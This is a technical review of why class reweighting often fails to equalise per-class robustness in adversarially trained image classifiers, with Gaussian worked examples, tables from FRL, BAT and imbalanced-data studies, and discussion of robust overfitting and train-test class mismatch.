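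Shah and colleagues applied the method to 22 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers by AutoAttack accuracy. None of these networks uses the reweighting schemes, so the audit describes the problem in networks without class weights. Seventeen of the networks are for CIFAR-10 and five are for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. In the ImageNet networks, the gap between the strongest and weakest class is between 1.13 and 1.23, out of a possible 1.25. Two of the five have a class with a score of 0.000, the same class in both.

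Any correctly classified image adds to its class's score, so if a class scores zero, the network must get nearly all of that class's images wrong, or only barely right, even without an attack. The problem for such a class is standard error.

The ImageNet scores are also uncertain. Shah and colleagues bound the sampling error at 0.069 for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, with 1,000 images per class. The same formula gives 0.41 for ImageNet, with 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, but even on CIFAR-10 the weakest class scores below 0.069 in seven of the 17 networks, so the bound can't rule out a true score of zero for those classes.

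Class gaps are also hard to compare between networks because the score depends on how confident a network's outputs are, which varies with the training method. The network with the widest gap on CIFAR-10 (0.435) and the one with the narrowest (0.111) have almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 72.9% and 73.7%. Their average scores are 0.488 and 0.105, so the first network's scores are larger overall. Shah and colleagues correct for confidence by rescaling the outputs until the scores rank the networks in the same order as their clean accuracies. This raises the rank correlation with RobustBench's order from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, but they report class gaps from the scores before rescaling.

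Their finding that more robust networks are more unequal still holds, but more weakly, when robustness is measured by AutoAttack accuracy instead of their own score. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between AutoAttack accuracy and the gap is about 0.6. Relative to the mean, however, more robust networks are less unequal on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 for the least robust of the five networks and 0.30 for the most robust.

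## Why can a larger weight fail to make a class more robust?

A class weight changes how much errors on that class count in the training loss, but it doesn't make the classes easier to tell apart. If the classes overlap under attack, a larger weight on the weak class improves accuracy there but reduces it on other classes, and past some point one of those becomes the weakest. If the network has fitted all its training images, no training errors remain to reweight, so the weight has almost no effect on the final network.

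### Two overlapping classes

Xu and colleagues explain unequal robust accuracy with a model small enough to solve by hand. Two classes are equally common. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a normal distribution around the centre of its class:

$$x \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal N(\theta,\; r^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y=+1\\[2pt] \mathcal N(-\theta,\; \sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y=-1\end{cases}\qquad \theta=(\eta,\dots,\eta),\quad r>1$$

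The class $+1$ is more scattered, and the linear classifier with the lowest average error makes more mistakes on it, so it is the harder class. By symmetry the best classifier gives all $d$ inputs the same importance and labels a point $+1$ when $\sum_j x_j + b > 0$. Ordinary and adversarial training can then differ only in $b$, which sets where the boundary lies. For ordinary training the best value is $b=g(\eta)$, with

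$$g(u)=\frac{r^2+1}{r^2-1}\,d\,u-r\sqrt{\frac{4d^2u^2}{(r^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

For adversarial training, $b = g(\eta-\epsilon)$. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every point straight towards the other class, so training against that attack is the same as ordinary training on classes whose centres are $\epsilon$ closer to zero. Since $g$ is increasing, adversarial training gives a smaller $b$ than ordinary training, and fewer points get the label $+1$. This moves the boundary towards the harder class, which raises that class's standard error and lowers the easier class's.

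On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises the standard error of every class, which this model doesn't reproduce. An extended model therefore adds many "non-robust" input features whose class centres lie less than $\epsilon$ from zero, so an attacker can make them indicate the wrong class. A robust classifier can't rely on these features as an ordinary one does, so both classes lose accuracy on clean data, and the harder class loses more.

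### A worked case

Take one input, with the easy class centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and $\epsilon=0.5$. The classifier labels everything above a threshold $t$ as the hard class. Under attack the centres are effectively at −1.5 and +1.5, so with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution the robust errors are

$$\text{easy: } \Phi\big(-(t+1.5)\big),\qquad \text{hard: } \Phi\Big(\frac{t-1.5}{2}\Big)$$

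Raising $t$ lowers the first and raises the second. Training with a weight on the hard class minimises their weighted sum, which puts $t$ where the weighted densities of the shifted classes are equal.

| Weight, hard to easy | Threshold | Robust error, easy class | Robust error, hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −0.08 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| 2:1 | −0.50 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
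| 4:1 | −1.03 | 32.0% | 10.3% | 21.1% |

Doubling the weight works well here, improving the worst class by 5.6 points while the average worsens by 1.3. At 4:1 the hard class improves again, but the easy class's error rises to 32%, higher than the hard class's error ever was. Above about 7.7:1, the classifier minimizes the weighted objective by labeling every input as the hard class. In Li and Liu's fixed-weight sweep, worst-class accuracy also rises and then falls as the weight increases.

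No ratio brings the worst class below 15.9%. That minimum occurs where the two errors are equal, and it is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{distance between centres}-2\epsilon}{\text{sum of the two standard deviations}}\right)=\Phi\left(-\frac{4-1}{1+2}\right)$$

The weight does not appear in the formula. Dynamic weights and DRO would reach the 2:1 ratio without a search, but they can't improve on it. If the network instead learned features that put the centres at ±2.5, the same formula would give 9.1%.

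The threshold from ordinary training, −0.34, gives robust errors of 12.3% and 17.9%. Compared with that, adversarial training in this example lowers the average robust error by half a point but raises the worst class's by 3.6 points. Real networks trained without attacks have far higher robust errors because they rely on non-robust inputs, which this one-input example lacks. The example also fixes the features in advance, whereas a class weight in a deep network might change what the network learns, which would need to be tested experimentally.

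### What weights did to boundary error in FRL

The table compares FRL's class weights with its variant that enlarges the perturbation radius of weak classes instead. Each cell gives the highest boundary error and the highest robust error of any class, in per cent, under PGD with a tolerance of 5%.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Weights only | Larger radii only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
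| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 55.9 / 82.7 | 54.2 / 73.3 | 50.6 / 75.5 | 44.5 / 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 53.0 / 78.8 | 53.3 / 76.8 | 49.6 / 70.5 | 46.7 / 67.1 |
| SVHN, PreAct-ResNet18 | 53.9 / 73.7 | 56.4 / 69.7 | 49.6 / 67.0 | 51.2 / 64.0 |
| SVHN, WRN28 | 57.3 / 71.2 | 56.9 / 70.7 | 52.1 / 65.5 | 52.1 / 63.1 |

The two numbers in a cell can belong to different classes. For example, in the PGD-trained network in the first row, the cat class has the highest robust error, but the deer class has the highest boundary error.

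In that row, weights alone cut the worst robust error by 9.4 points but the worst boundary error by only 1.7. The gain came through clean accuracy, as the worst standard error fell from 33.8% to 22.5%. Average robust error rose from 56.4% to 57.6%. Because robust error on the cat class fell by at least 9.4 points, it must have risen on the other nine classes by an average of at least about 2.4 points. Compared with TRADES at $1/\lambda=6$, which uses no class weights, weights alone give a worst robust error 4.3 points lower and an average robust error 8.3 points higher.

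Across the four rows, weights alone changed the worst boundary error by −1.7, +0.3, +2.5 and −0.4 points, which is no consistent effect. Larger radii lowered it every time, by 3.4 to 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reweighting can't make a class more robust relative to the others and that a larger radius can. Their results support this for boundary error. For robust error the first row is an exception, since weights alone reached 73.3% and larger radii alone 75.5%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the two-point difference may be chance, and with a tolerance of 7% the errors are nearly equal, at 75.2% and 75.1%. In the other three rows, larger radii alone gave a lower robust error than weights alone by 2.7 to 6.3 points, and on the WRN28 networks weights alone hardly help.

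To find out why, the researchers took one class, the deer, and multiplied the weight of its boundary error by up to 4.5 while they left the other classes alone. The boundary error of the deer fell and its standard error rose. When they enlarged the radius for deer by up to 2.5 times instead, boundary error fell and standard error did not rise. They show both results only as plots. (An earlier passage in the paper states that a large weight does not reduce boundary error. The plot shows that it does, at the expense of standard error.)

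A larger weight can fail partly because boundary error leaves out images that the network gets wrong without an attack. On deer, the PGD-trained network has a standard error of 20.8% and a boundary error of 53.9%. Suppose a larger weight made the network misclassify another 10% of all deer images without an attack, and that it had previously got these images wrong only under attack. Boundary error would fall to 43.9%, standard error would rise to 30.8%, and robust error would stay at 74.7%. The loss that FRL uses for boundary error makes this easy because, like the penalty in TRADES, it does not depend on the label. The network can lower it by giving the same wrong answer with and without the attack.

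This is evidence against a separate weight on boundary error. It matters less for WAT and FAAL, which apply one weight to a class's whole loss, including the part that depends on the label.

### Tests on single images and on fewer classes

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) make a stronger criticism in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, which proposes a rival method called BAT. They argue that FRL makes classes more equal by weakening the strong ones, and they trace the problem to how the attack treats classes during training. PGD needs fewer steps to break some classes than others, and the images it breaks are misclassified into a few favoured classes. They conjecture that no weight on the loss can fix this.

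Their own comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 20 steps:

| Method | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.9 | 81.2 |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda=6$ | 47.4 | 73.8 |
| FRL, tolerance 5% | 53.6 | 80.6 |
| FRL, tolerance 7% | 51.3 | 76.2 |
| FAT | 51.5 | 83.2 |
| GAIRAT | 49.2 | 79.3 |
| BAT | 44.5 | 70.3 |

FRL does worse than plain TRADES on both measures here. But they ran only a version that combines weights with larger radii, never weights alone, so their statement that class reweighting "is not actually useful to robust fairness" goes further than the experiment. They also write that FRL at 7% worsened the average robust error by 1.64 points, but their own numbers show that it fell by 1.64. The more serious problem is that FRL's results are not dependable. Its worst-class error is 80.6% here but 69.5% in the original paper, with the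 same tolerance and dataset and nearly the same network. One of the two groups may have tuned the method better or picked its final network differently.

FAT and GAIRAT treat individual images differently instead of whole classes. FAT (friendly adversarial training) stops an attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, which reduces the loss from images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives images near the boundary more weight. FAT reduced the worst class's error on clean images from 31.4% to 27.8% but increased it under attack. GAIRAT increased the clean error to 34.9% and reduced the error under attack by about two points. Neither came near TRADES in the worst class. Pethick and colleagues' sampling weights for single images also had little effect.

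In another experiment, which was not designed to test class weights, Sun and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 without four of its weak classes (bird, cat, deer and dog), and then without four strong ones (car, frog, ship and truck). The worst-class robust error fell from 81.2% to 49.3% without the weak classes, but only to 80.5% without the strong ones. Leaving out a class gives it a weight of zero and also removes its label from the possible wrong answers, so it does more for the remaining classes than any reweighting scheme does. If the cats had been weak because the cars and ships took up too much of the training, removing the strong classes should have helped them a lot. The weak classes seem to lose most of their accuracy to each other, and moving weight away from trucks does little to separate cats from dogs. A developer can still move weight among the weak classes, but then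 one hard class gains what another loses, much as in the worked case.

### When a network fits every training image

In the Gaussian model the weight has a strong effect, if not always the desired one. Ordinary training of large networks often shows the opposite. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to separate the cats of CIFAR-10 from the dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They varied the weight ratio between 256:1 and 1:256 and continued for 1,000 epochs. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end there was no clear relation between the two. The networks even agreed on individual images. After a majority vote over nine random seeds for each weighting, the 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test labels on average,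 while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. (The vote removes some noise, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

To see why, consider two classes that a linear classifier can separate completely. Let $m$ be an image's margin, its distance from the boundary on the correct side, and let $s$ be the overall scale of the classifier's outputs. For large $s$ the cross-entropy of a correctly classified image is about $e^{-sm}$. With a class weight $w$ it becomes

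$$w\,e^{-sm}=e^{-(sm-\ln w)}$$

Training can always lower this loss by increasing $s$, so $s$ keeps growing. The images closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary settles where the pulls from the two sides balance. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the smallest margins on either side, this happens when

$$m_+-m_-=\frac{\ln(w_+/w_-)}{s}$$

A weight ratio of 256 has a logarithm of about 5.5, so it moves the two margins apart by 0.55 at $s=10$ but only 0.0055 at $s=1000$. In the limit the boundary lies midway between the nearest images, wherever the weights started. Soudry and colleagues proved this result for linear classifiers, and Byrd and Lipton built their experiments on it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account that extends to weights learned together with the model.

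Dynamic weights do not escape. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse every scheme that gives each training image a weight at each step, fixed or changing. ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. Their class includes group DRO, whose weights follow the same exponential rule as Hedge. The core of the proof is short for a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training images. Each gradient step is

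$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of image $i$ and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. Whatever the weights are, the step is a combination of the training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so $\theta$ can only move within the space that these images span. If the images are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable in this way fits all the labels. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at that point. The weights change the path and not the end.

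The same paper gives conditions under which the training error reaches zero. The learning rate must be small, and the weights must converge to positive constants. The paper also extends the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the weighted and unweighted predictions on any test input shrinks as the network gets wider. In a small experiment on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, training with equal weights, class-balancing weights and group DRO all led to the same parameters.

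Weights can still be useful in practice, because developers rarely train that long or without restrictions. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect, presumably because it keeps $s$ from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. In a residual network the effect survived 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation and vanished without it, and they could not explain why. Unlike weighting, leaving out images of one class changes which points the boundary must avoid, and it changed the predictions even where weighting did not. Zhai and colleagues add that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance markedly. Otherwise the final model stays close to the unweighted one.

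### Does the effect vanish under adversarial training?

All of these results require a network that fits its training data. Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 makes fitting much harder, and more so for some images than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves for a simple linear model that an attack widens the gap in gradient size between images near the decision boundary and images far from it, and more so at a larger radius. In CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (over 255), the average error on the 10,000 easiest training images hardly changed as the radius grew, but the error on the 10,000 hardest rose steeply.

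In ordinary training, test accuracy barely falls as the network goes on to fit its hard images. In adversarial training at radius 8/255, robust accuracy on the hard images begins to climb only after the learning rate is lowered at epoch 100, and at the same point robust accuracy on the test set begins to fall quickly. Robust accuracy on the easy training images does not change. The researchers interpret this as memorisation, meaning that the network learns the labels of particular images but nothing that carries over to new ones. Removing the hard images for the rest of the run raised test accuracy in both kinds of training, and more so in adversarial training.

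For much of a typical run, an adversarially trained network still makes many errors that class weights can shift between classes, so the weights should keep their influence. Their influence should also last because the networks in this literature usually have batch normalisation and train for 100 to 200 epochs, far fewer than the 1,000 in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The proof for linear models doesn't carry over directly, because the attacked images used as inputs change with the network, so the training steps no longer stay within one fixed space.

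Class weights may have less effect late in training, because the network begins to memorise its hard images and their loss falls. A larger weight on cats also multiplies the loss of every hard cat image instead of removing it. No experiment here separates the helpful effect of a class weight from the harmful one, but the harm probably grows after the learning rate drops.

*Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests whether weights still matter by comparing ordinary and adversarial training on the same data. The training set had 5,000 cats and only 50 horses from CIFAR-10, and the horses were given a weight between 1 and 200 times that of the cats. Under ordinary training, a larger weight raised accuracy on horses and lowered it only slightly on cats. Under adversarial training with equal weights, both clean and robust accuracy were 0% on horses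 and 100% on cats. At a ratio of 150:1, robust accuracy was near 50% for each class and clean accuracy was about 60%.

Random guessing would achieve 50% on a two-class problem. The weight did move the boundary across the data, as in the Gaussian model, but it didn't give the network a useful way to tell attacked horses from attacked cats. In plots of the networks' internal features, the two classes form separate groups after ordinary training and mix after adversarial training, which fits this interpretation.

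### Unequal numbers of images

In that experiment the weight also corrected for something that balanced data doesn't have. Wang and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with the same spread, where one class is $K$ times as common as the other and the developer multiplies the loss of the rare class by $\rho$. With one input, centres at $\pm\eta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best threshold is

$$b=\frac{\ln(\rho/K)}{2S},\qquad S=\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}$$

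where $S$ measures how separable the classes are and the rare class lies below the threshold. (The paper's version for several inputs has an extra factor equal to their number, which appears to be a slip.) Setting $\rho=K$ puts the threshold back at zero, the best place for test data with equal class sizes. This is the main difference from balanced data, where the boundary already minimises the average error and a weight can only move it away from there.

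How much the correction takes from the common class depends on $S$. Suppose that $K=100$ and the centres are at ±2.

| Standard deviation | $S$ | Errors with equal weights, rare / common | Errors with $\rho=100$, rare / common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19.8% / 0.1% | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90.4% / 0.05% | 15.9% / 15.9% |

The common class loses about 2 points when the classes are well separated and almost 16 when they are poorly separated. The paper proves the general form of this result for large $K$ and uses it to explain why adversarial training, which separates classes poorly, is so sensitive to weights.

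The same dependence appears across all ten classes of CIFAR-10. With 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the other five, ordinary training gave the large classes about twice the clean accuracy of the small ones. With PGD training the ratio was 16 to 1, and three of the small classes had 0% accuracy even without an attack. Wang and colleagues then tried the usual corrections for unbalanced data. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18, first over all ten classes and then over the five small ones.

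| Method | Large classes 10 times as big | Large classes 100 times as big |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 37.0 / 14.2 | 30.4 / 1.6 |
| Weights by class size | 41.3 / 42.2 | 25.6 / 10.3 |
| Weights by class size, focal loss | 41.2 / 41.0 | 14.5 / 0.0 |
| Weights from epoch 160 of 200, LDAM loss | 45.2 / 45.0 | 31.4 / 16.3 |
| The same, with a feature-separation loss (SRAT) | 45.6 / 46.0 | 33.5 / 18.9 |

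A larger weight can make 50 horse images count as much as 5,000, but it adds no new images. At the milder imbalance, weighting by class size tripled robust accuracy on the small classes and raised overall robust accuracy by more than four points. At 100 to 1, the small classes gained less than nine points and overall robust accuracy fell by almost five. Focal loss, which reduces the loss of images that the network already gets right, collapsed completely with the same kind of weights. When class sizes fell off gradually instead of in one step, most of the small classes had more than 50 images. The same weighting then raised robust accuracy on the small classes from 6.2% to 26.5% and overall robust accuracy from 26.9% to 29.0%, even though the largest class was still 100 times the size of the smallest.

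The last two rows show that most of the improvement comes from combining late weighting with LDAM, a loss that requires a wider margin for rare classes. This combination brings the small classes to 16.3%. SRAT tries to raise $S$, which no weight can do, by adding a term that pulls images of the same class together in the network's internal features and pushes other classes away. It adds a modest 2.6 points for the small classes and 2.1 overall, and these are single results.

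Most later work on unbalanced data has moved away from weights on the loss. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, count only a handful of papers on adversarial training with such data, most of which build on the balanced softmax, which adjusts the network's outputs by class frequency. Their method instead uses a larger perturbation radius for rare classes and a smaller one for common classes. In a Gaussian model with one kind of input, this would have the same effect as a weight. The larger radius moves the attacked centre of the rare class closer to the boundary, which pushes the boundary away from that class but leaves the classes no further apart.

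Their model, like the extended one of Xu and colleagues, includes non-robust inputs, which give the radius a second effect. They prove that if the training radius for a class is large enough to reverse the non-robust inputs but not the robust ones, no training step lowers the classifier's reliance on robust inputs or raises its reliance on non-robust ones. A class weight does not guarantee this, because it leaves the attack unchanged. This may partly explain why larger radii lowered boundary error in all four of FRL's experiments and weights did not.

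## Does a class's robustness on training data predict its robustness on test data?

A class's robustness on training data partly predicts its robustness on test data. FAAL and CFOL choose their weights from training images alone, and they raise worst-class test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by eight points or more, so the training images must contain useful information. But a network can be weakest on one class in training and on another in testing, and weights computed from training errors then favor the wrong class. It is unclear how often this happens, because the main evidence is a single figure.

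### Ten classes, measured twice

The figure comes from Jin and colleagues, who use it to argue for their own method, which has no explicit class weights. They adversarially trained a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10, attacked its training and test images with AutoAttack, and computed each class's robust accuracy on each set. They conclude that the least robust class on the training images need not be the least robust on the test images. They then fine-tuned the network separately with FRL, FAAL and their own method, and compared the classes' training and test accuracies each time.

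They summarised the agreement with two statistics. Let $a_k$ be the robust accuracy of class $k$ on training images and $b_k$ its robust accuracy on test images. The covariance is

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)$$

A class adds to it when it is above average on both sets or below average on both, and subtracts from it when it is above average on only one. The Kendall rank correlation ignores the size of the differences and looks only at the order of the classes:

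$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of classes that have the same order on both sets, and $D$ is the number whose order reverses. $\tau$ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers $\tau$ by about 0.04.

Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL lowered both statistics relative to the original network, while fine-tuning with the method of Jin and colleagues gave higher values than either. They infer that explicit reweighting can widen the mismatch between training and test data, and that this limits how much it can improve the worst class. The paper shows the statistics only in a plot.

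### How training errors can pick the wrong class

Suppose a developer computes weights with an exponential rule like WAT's, in which a class's weight is proportional to $e^{5\times\text{error}}$. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Class | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Weight from training errors | Weight from test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
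| Deer | 45% | 35% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Car | 80% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Deer is the weakest class on the training images, so it gets the largest weight. Suppose a change to the network would fix 4% of the deer images and break 4% of the cat images in both the training and test sets. Training makes this change because it improves the weighted objective, in which deer count for more than cats (0.51 against 0.40). But cat was already the weakest class on the test images, and its accuracy there falls from 25% to 21%.

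The cause is the cat's gap between training and test accuracy, which is 25 points, compared with 10 for each of the other two classes. If all three gaps were 10, training errors would give the same weights as test errors, because adding the same amount to every error leaves exponential weights unchanged. FRL compares each class with the average, so a gap common to all classes cancels there too. Only differences between the classes' gaps can misdirect the weights.

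In this example the covariance is 281 squared percentage points, and $\tau$ is 1/3 because one of the three pairs is out of order. The Pearson correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, is 0.94, so a high correlation doesn't rule out weighting the wrong class. With many classes, a high $\tau$ doesn't rule it out either. If only the two weakest of ten classes swap places, $\tau$ is still 0.96.

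### What the figure can support

Jin and colleagues write that FRL, WAT and FAAL weight classes by their robust performance on the training set. FAAL does compute its weights from each training batch, but FRL and WAT measure class performance on held-out images. So if FRL lowers the agreement between training and test accuracy, it can't be because its weights follow the training errors.

A likelier reason is that weights act more strongly on the images that the network trains on than on new ones. When a developer raises the cat's weight, the network fits the cat training images better, and only part of that improvement carries over. The cat's gap grows, and its rank on the training set can rise while its rank on the test set stays where it was. This can happen in a network that the weights have clearly improved, as in a second invented example:

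| | Cat, training / test | Deer, training / test | Car, training / test | Covariance | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 40 / 25 | 50 / 33 | 84 / 74 | 403 | 1 |
| After reweighting | 58 / 35 | 56 / 37 | 70 / 58 | 63 | 1/3 |

The worst class gains ten points on the test images and the average hardly changes, yet both statistics fall sharply. The Pearson correlation drops only from 1.00 to 0.98. Covariance falls mainly because the class accuracies have moved closer together, which is the goal of reweighting.

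The same contraction occurs in real networks. In Li and Liu's ResNet-18 experiments, the variance of the class accuracies under AutoAttack was 0.0278 for TRADES, 0.0181 for FRL with weights and larger radii, and 0.0155 for WAT. If the class accuracies on the training images contracted by the same factor and their correlation with the test accuracies stayed the same, the covariance would fall by 35% with FRL and 44% with WAT, without any new mismatch between training and test robustness.

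Ranks also become less stable as the accuracies converge. If two classes have true test accuracies of 35% and 37%, a measurement with 1,000 test images per class puts them in the wrong order about 18% of the time. If a method made all ten classes equally robust, their order on either set would be random. $\tau$ would then be zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the method would seem to have eliminated all agreement between training and test even though it had equalized the classes.

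Contraction doesn't explain everything in the figure, though. The method of Jin and colleagues equalises the classes about as much as the reweighting schemes do, at least in their experiments on a larger network (WRN-34-10). There the gap between the best and worst classes was 53.9 points for TRADES, 40.3 after FRL, 42.1 after FAAL with AWP, and 42.2 after their own method. If the WRN-28-10 networks behaved the same way, the smaller spread would lower the covariance of all three methods by similar amounts, and the advantage of their method over FRL and FAAL would need another cause. That cause could be the absence of explicit weights, as they claim. The length of fine-tuning could also explain the advantage over FRL, which ran for 80 epochs in their main comparison while their method ran for two, but it can't explain the advantage over FAAL, which also ran for two.

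The figure doesn't include a network fine-tuned the same way with equal weights, which would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of more training. It also covers only one architecture, one dataset and ten classes, and Jin and colleagues report no repeated runs. A difference in $\tau$ of 0.1 between two networks means that two or three pairs of classes are ordered differently. A swap between the car and the ship changes $\tau$ as much as one between the cat and the deer, although only the second matters for worst-class accuracy.

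The weakest class on training data can differ from the weakest on test data only if the two classes' gaps between training and test robustness differ by more than their test robustness does. Jin and colleagues report that, for a PreAct-ResNet18 under AutoAttack, the average gap between training and test accuracy is 7.5 points with PGD training and 6.1 with TRADES. In the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues, the cat was about eight points less robust than the deer on test images. The deer would be less robust than the cat on training images only if the cat's gap exceeded the deer's by about eight points, which is more than either average gap. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two networks faced different attacks. When the two weakest classes are within a point or two of each other, their order can easily change, but choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

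Jin and colleagues add that the mismatch "may be inherent to the dataset" and that removing it was not the main aim of their method. Their method also computes its confusion matrix from training images, so it could favour the wrong classes.

"Inherent" could mean that the network fits its training images of some classes more closely than others. Measuring robustness on images it has never trained on would then identify the true weak class. Or CIFAR-10's test images of some classes may be harder than its training images of those classes, in which case a validation set taken from the training images would mislead in the same way. A developer could distinguish these explanations by measuring the same network's robustness on training, held-out and test images. If the ranking of classes on held-out images matches the test ranking and the training ranking does not, the network has fitted its training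 images. Jin and colleagues don't make this comparison.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust error on test images reaches a minimum and then rises, while robust error on training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues described this effect in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. As the gap between training and test accuracy grows, training errors become a less reliable basis for weighting classes.

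Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that test robustness peaked at epoch 108. The later decline is steeper at a radius of 8/255 than at smaller radii, and is mild at 2/255.

They explain it through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on such features, they compute how much each internal feature contributes to each class's output on attacked test images. They then calculate the cosine similarity of these contributions for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. The total rises until the most robust epoch and falls afterwards.

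Their reason is that a wheel raises the output for "truck" even when the picture shows a car. Standard training labels assign all the probability to one class, so any output for "truck" adds to the loss. Early in training this hardly matters, because the loss is high and wheels still help tell a car from a frog. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. In one of their pictures, the most robust network relies on the whole car, while the final network relies only on the roof and misclassifies the car under attack.

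Labels that give some probability to similar classes remove much of the incentive to drop the shared features. Adversarial training with such softened labels from a teacher network overfits less, and Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational, though the correlation holds across several architectures, datasets and attack types. Wei and colleagues also show in a synthetic data model that shared features help robust classification but are more sensitive than other features to the training loss.

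*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) offers another explanation, attributing the decline in test robustness to training the network to fit the hardest attacked images. It proves, for linear and more general models, that training on hard images generalises worse than training on easy ones, and that the difference grows with the attack radius. Every method it examines that reduces overfitting avoids fitting the hard images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* supports this explanation with experiments on removing hard images. It also finds that the late rise in training accuracy on hard images and the fall in test accuracy are both more severe at larger radii.

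### Do weak classes overfit more?

None of this work on overfitting reports how far test robustness falls in each class, so the evidence is indirect. A class's robustness on training data probably does predict the gap between its training and test accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* ranks images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Averaged over a class, that count is the class's training error summed over the epochs, so classes with high training error almost certainly contain more than their share of hard images, which the network memorises late in training.

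Classes with lower training accuracy also have more room to improve on the training set. Suppose a network's training robust accuracy is 35% on cats and 75% on cars when its test accuracy peaks, and later reaches 90% on both. Training accuracy has then risen by 55 points for cats and 15 for cars. If test accuracy has not changed in either class, the gap between training and test accuracy has grown by 40 points more for cats than for cars, even though the training error is now the same for both.

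A dynamic scheme that sets weights from training errors would respond to this by moving weight away from the cat class, because it seems to have caught up. A larger weight can speed up the shift by making the network fit the hard cat images sooner, which lowers their training loss and leads the scheme to reduce the weight. FAAL is less exposed to this problem when a developer uses it for only two epochs of fine-tuning.

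The evidence is weaker for the fall in test accuracy itself. The shared-feature explanation does not clearly predict a larger fall for weak classes. Losing the features that cats share with dogs should make the network confuse cats with frogs or ships more often, but it should matter less for telling cats from dogs. Yet the weak classes seem to lose most of their accuracy because the network mistakes them for one another. Wei and colleagues' main example of a shared feature, the wheel, concerns two of the stronger classes.

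*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian et al., 2021) tracked each class's robustness on test images over the training epochs. On several benchmark datasets, models learned easy classes before hard ones, as in ordinary training, but the imbalance between classes was more severe in adversarial training. So the order of the classes by robustness depends partly on when in training it is measured.

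Pethick and colleagues also compared stopping rules. In ordinary adversarial training, choosing the checkpoint by worst-class instead of average accuracy raised worst-class accuracy by about five points, so the two evidently peak at different epochs. Part of that gain is noise, since worst-class accuracy varies a lot between checkpoints, and the experiment does not show which peak comes earlier.

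### A bound on the worst class

Statistical learning theory offers limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Li and Liu prove one for the worst class. Let $\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{wc}}(f)$ be the largest class risk of network $f$ on the training images under attack, $\mathcal R_{\text{wc}}(f)$ the largest class risk on the underlying distribution, and $B$ the largest possible loss. If there are $|S|$ training images in $K$ equally large classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all networks in the class $\mathcal F$ at once,

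$$\mathcal R_{\text{wc}}(f)\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{wc}}(f)+2B\max_k \mathfrak R_{S_k}(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})+3B\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2|S|}}$$

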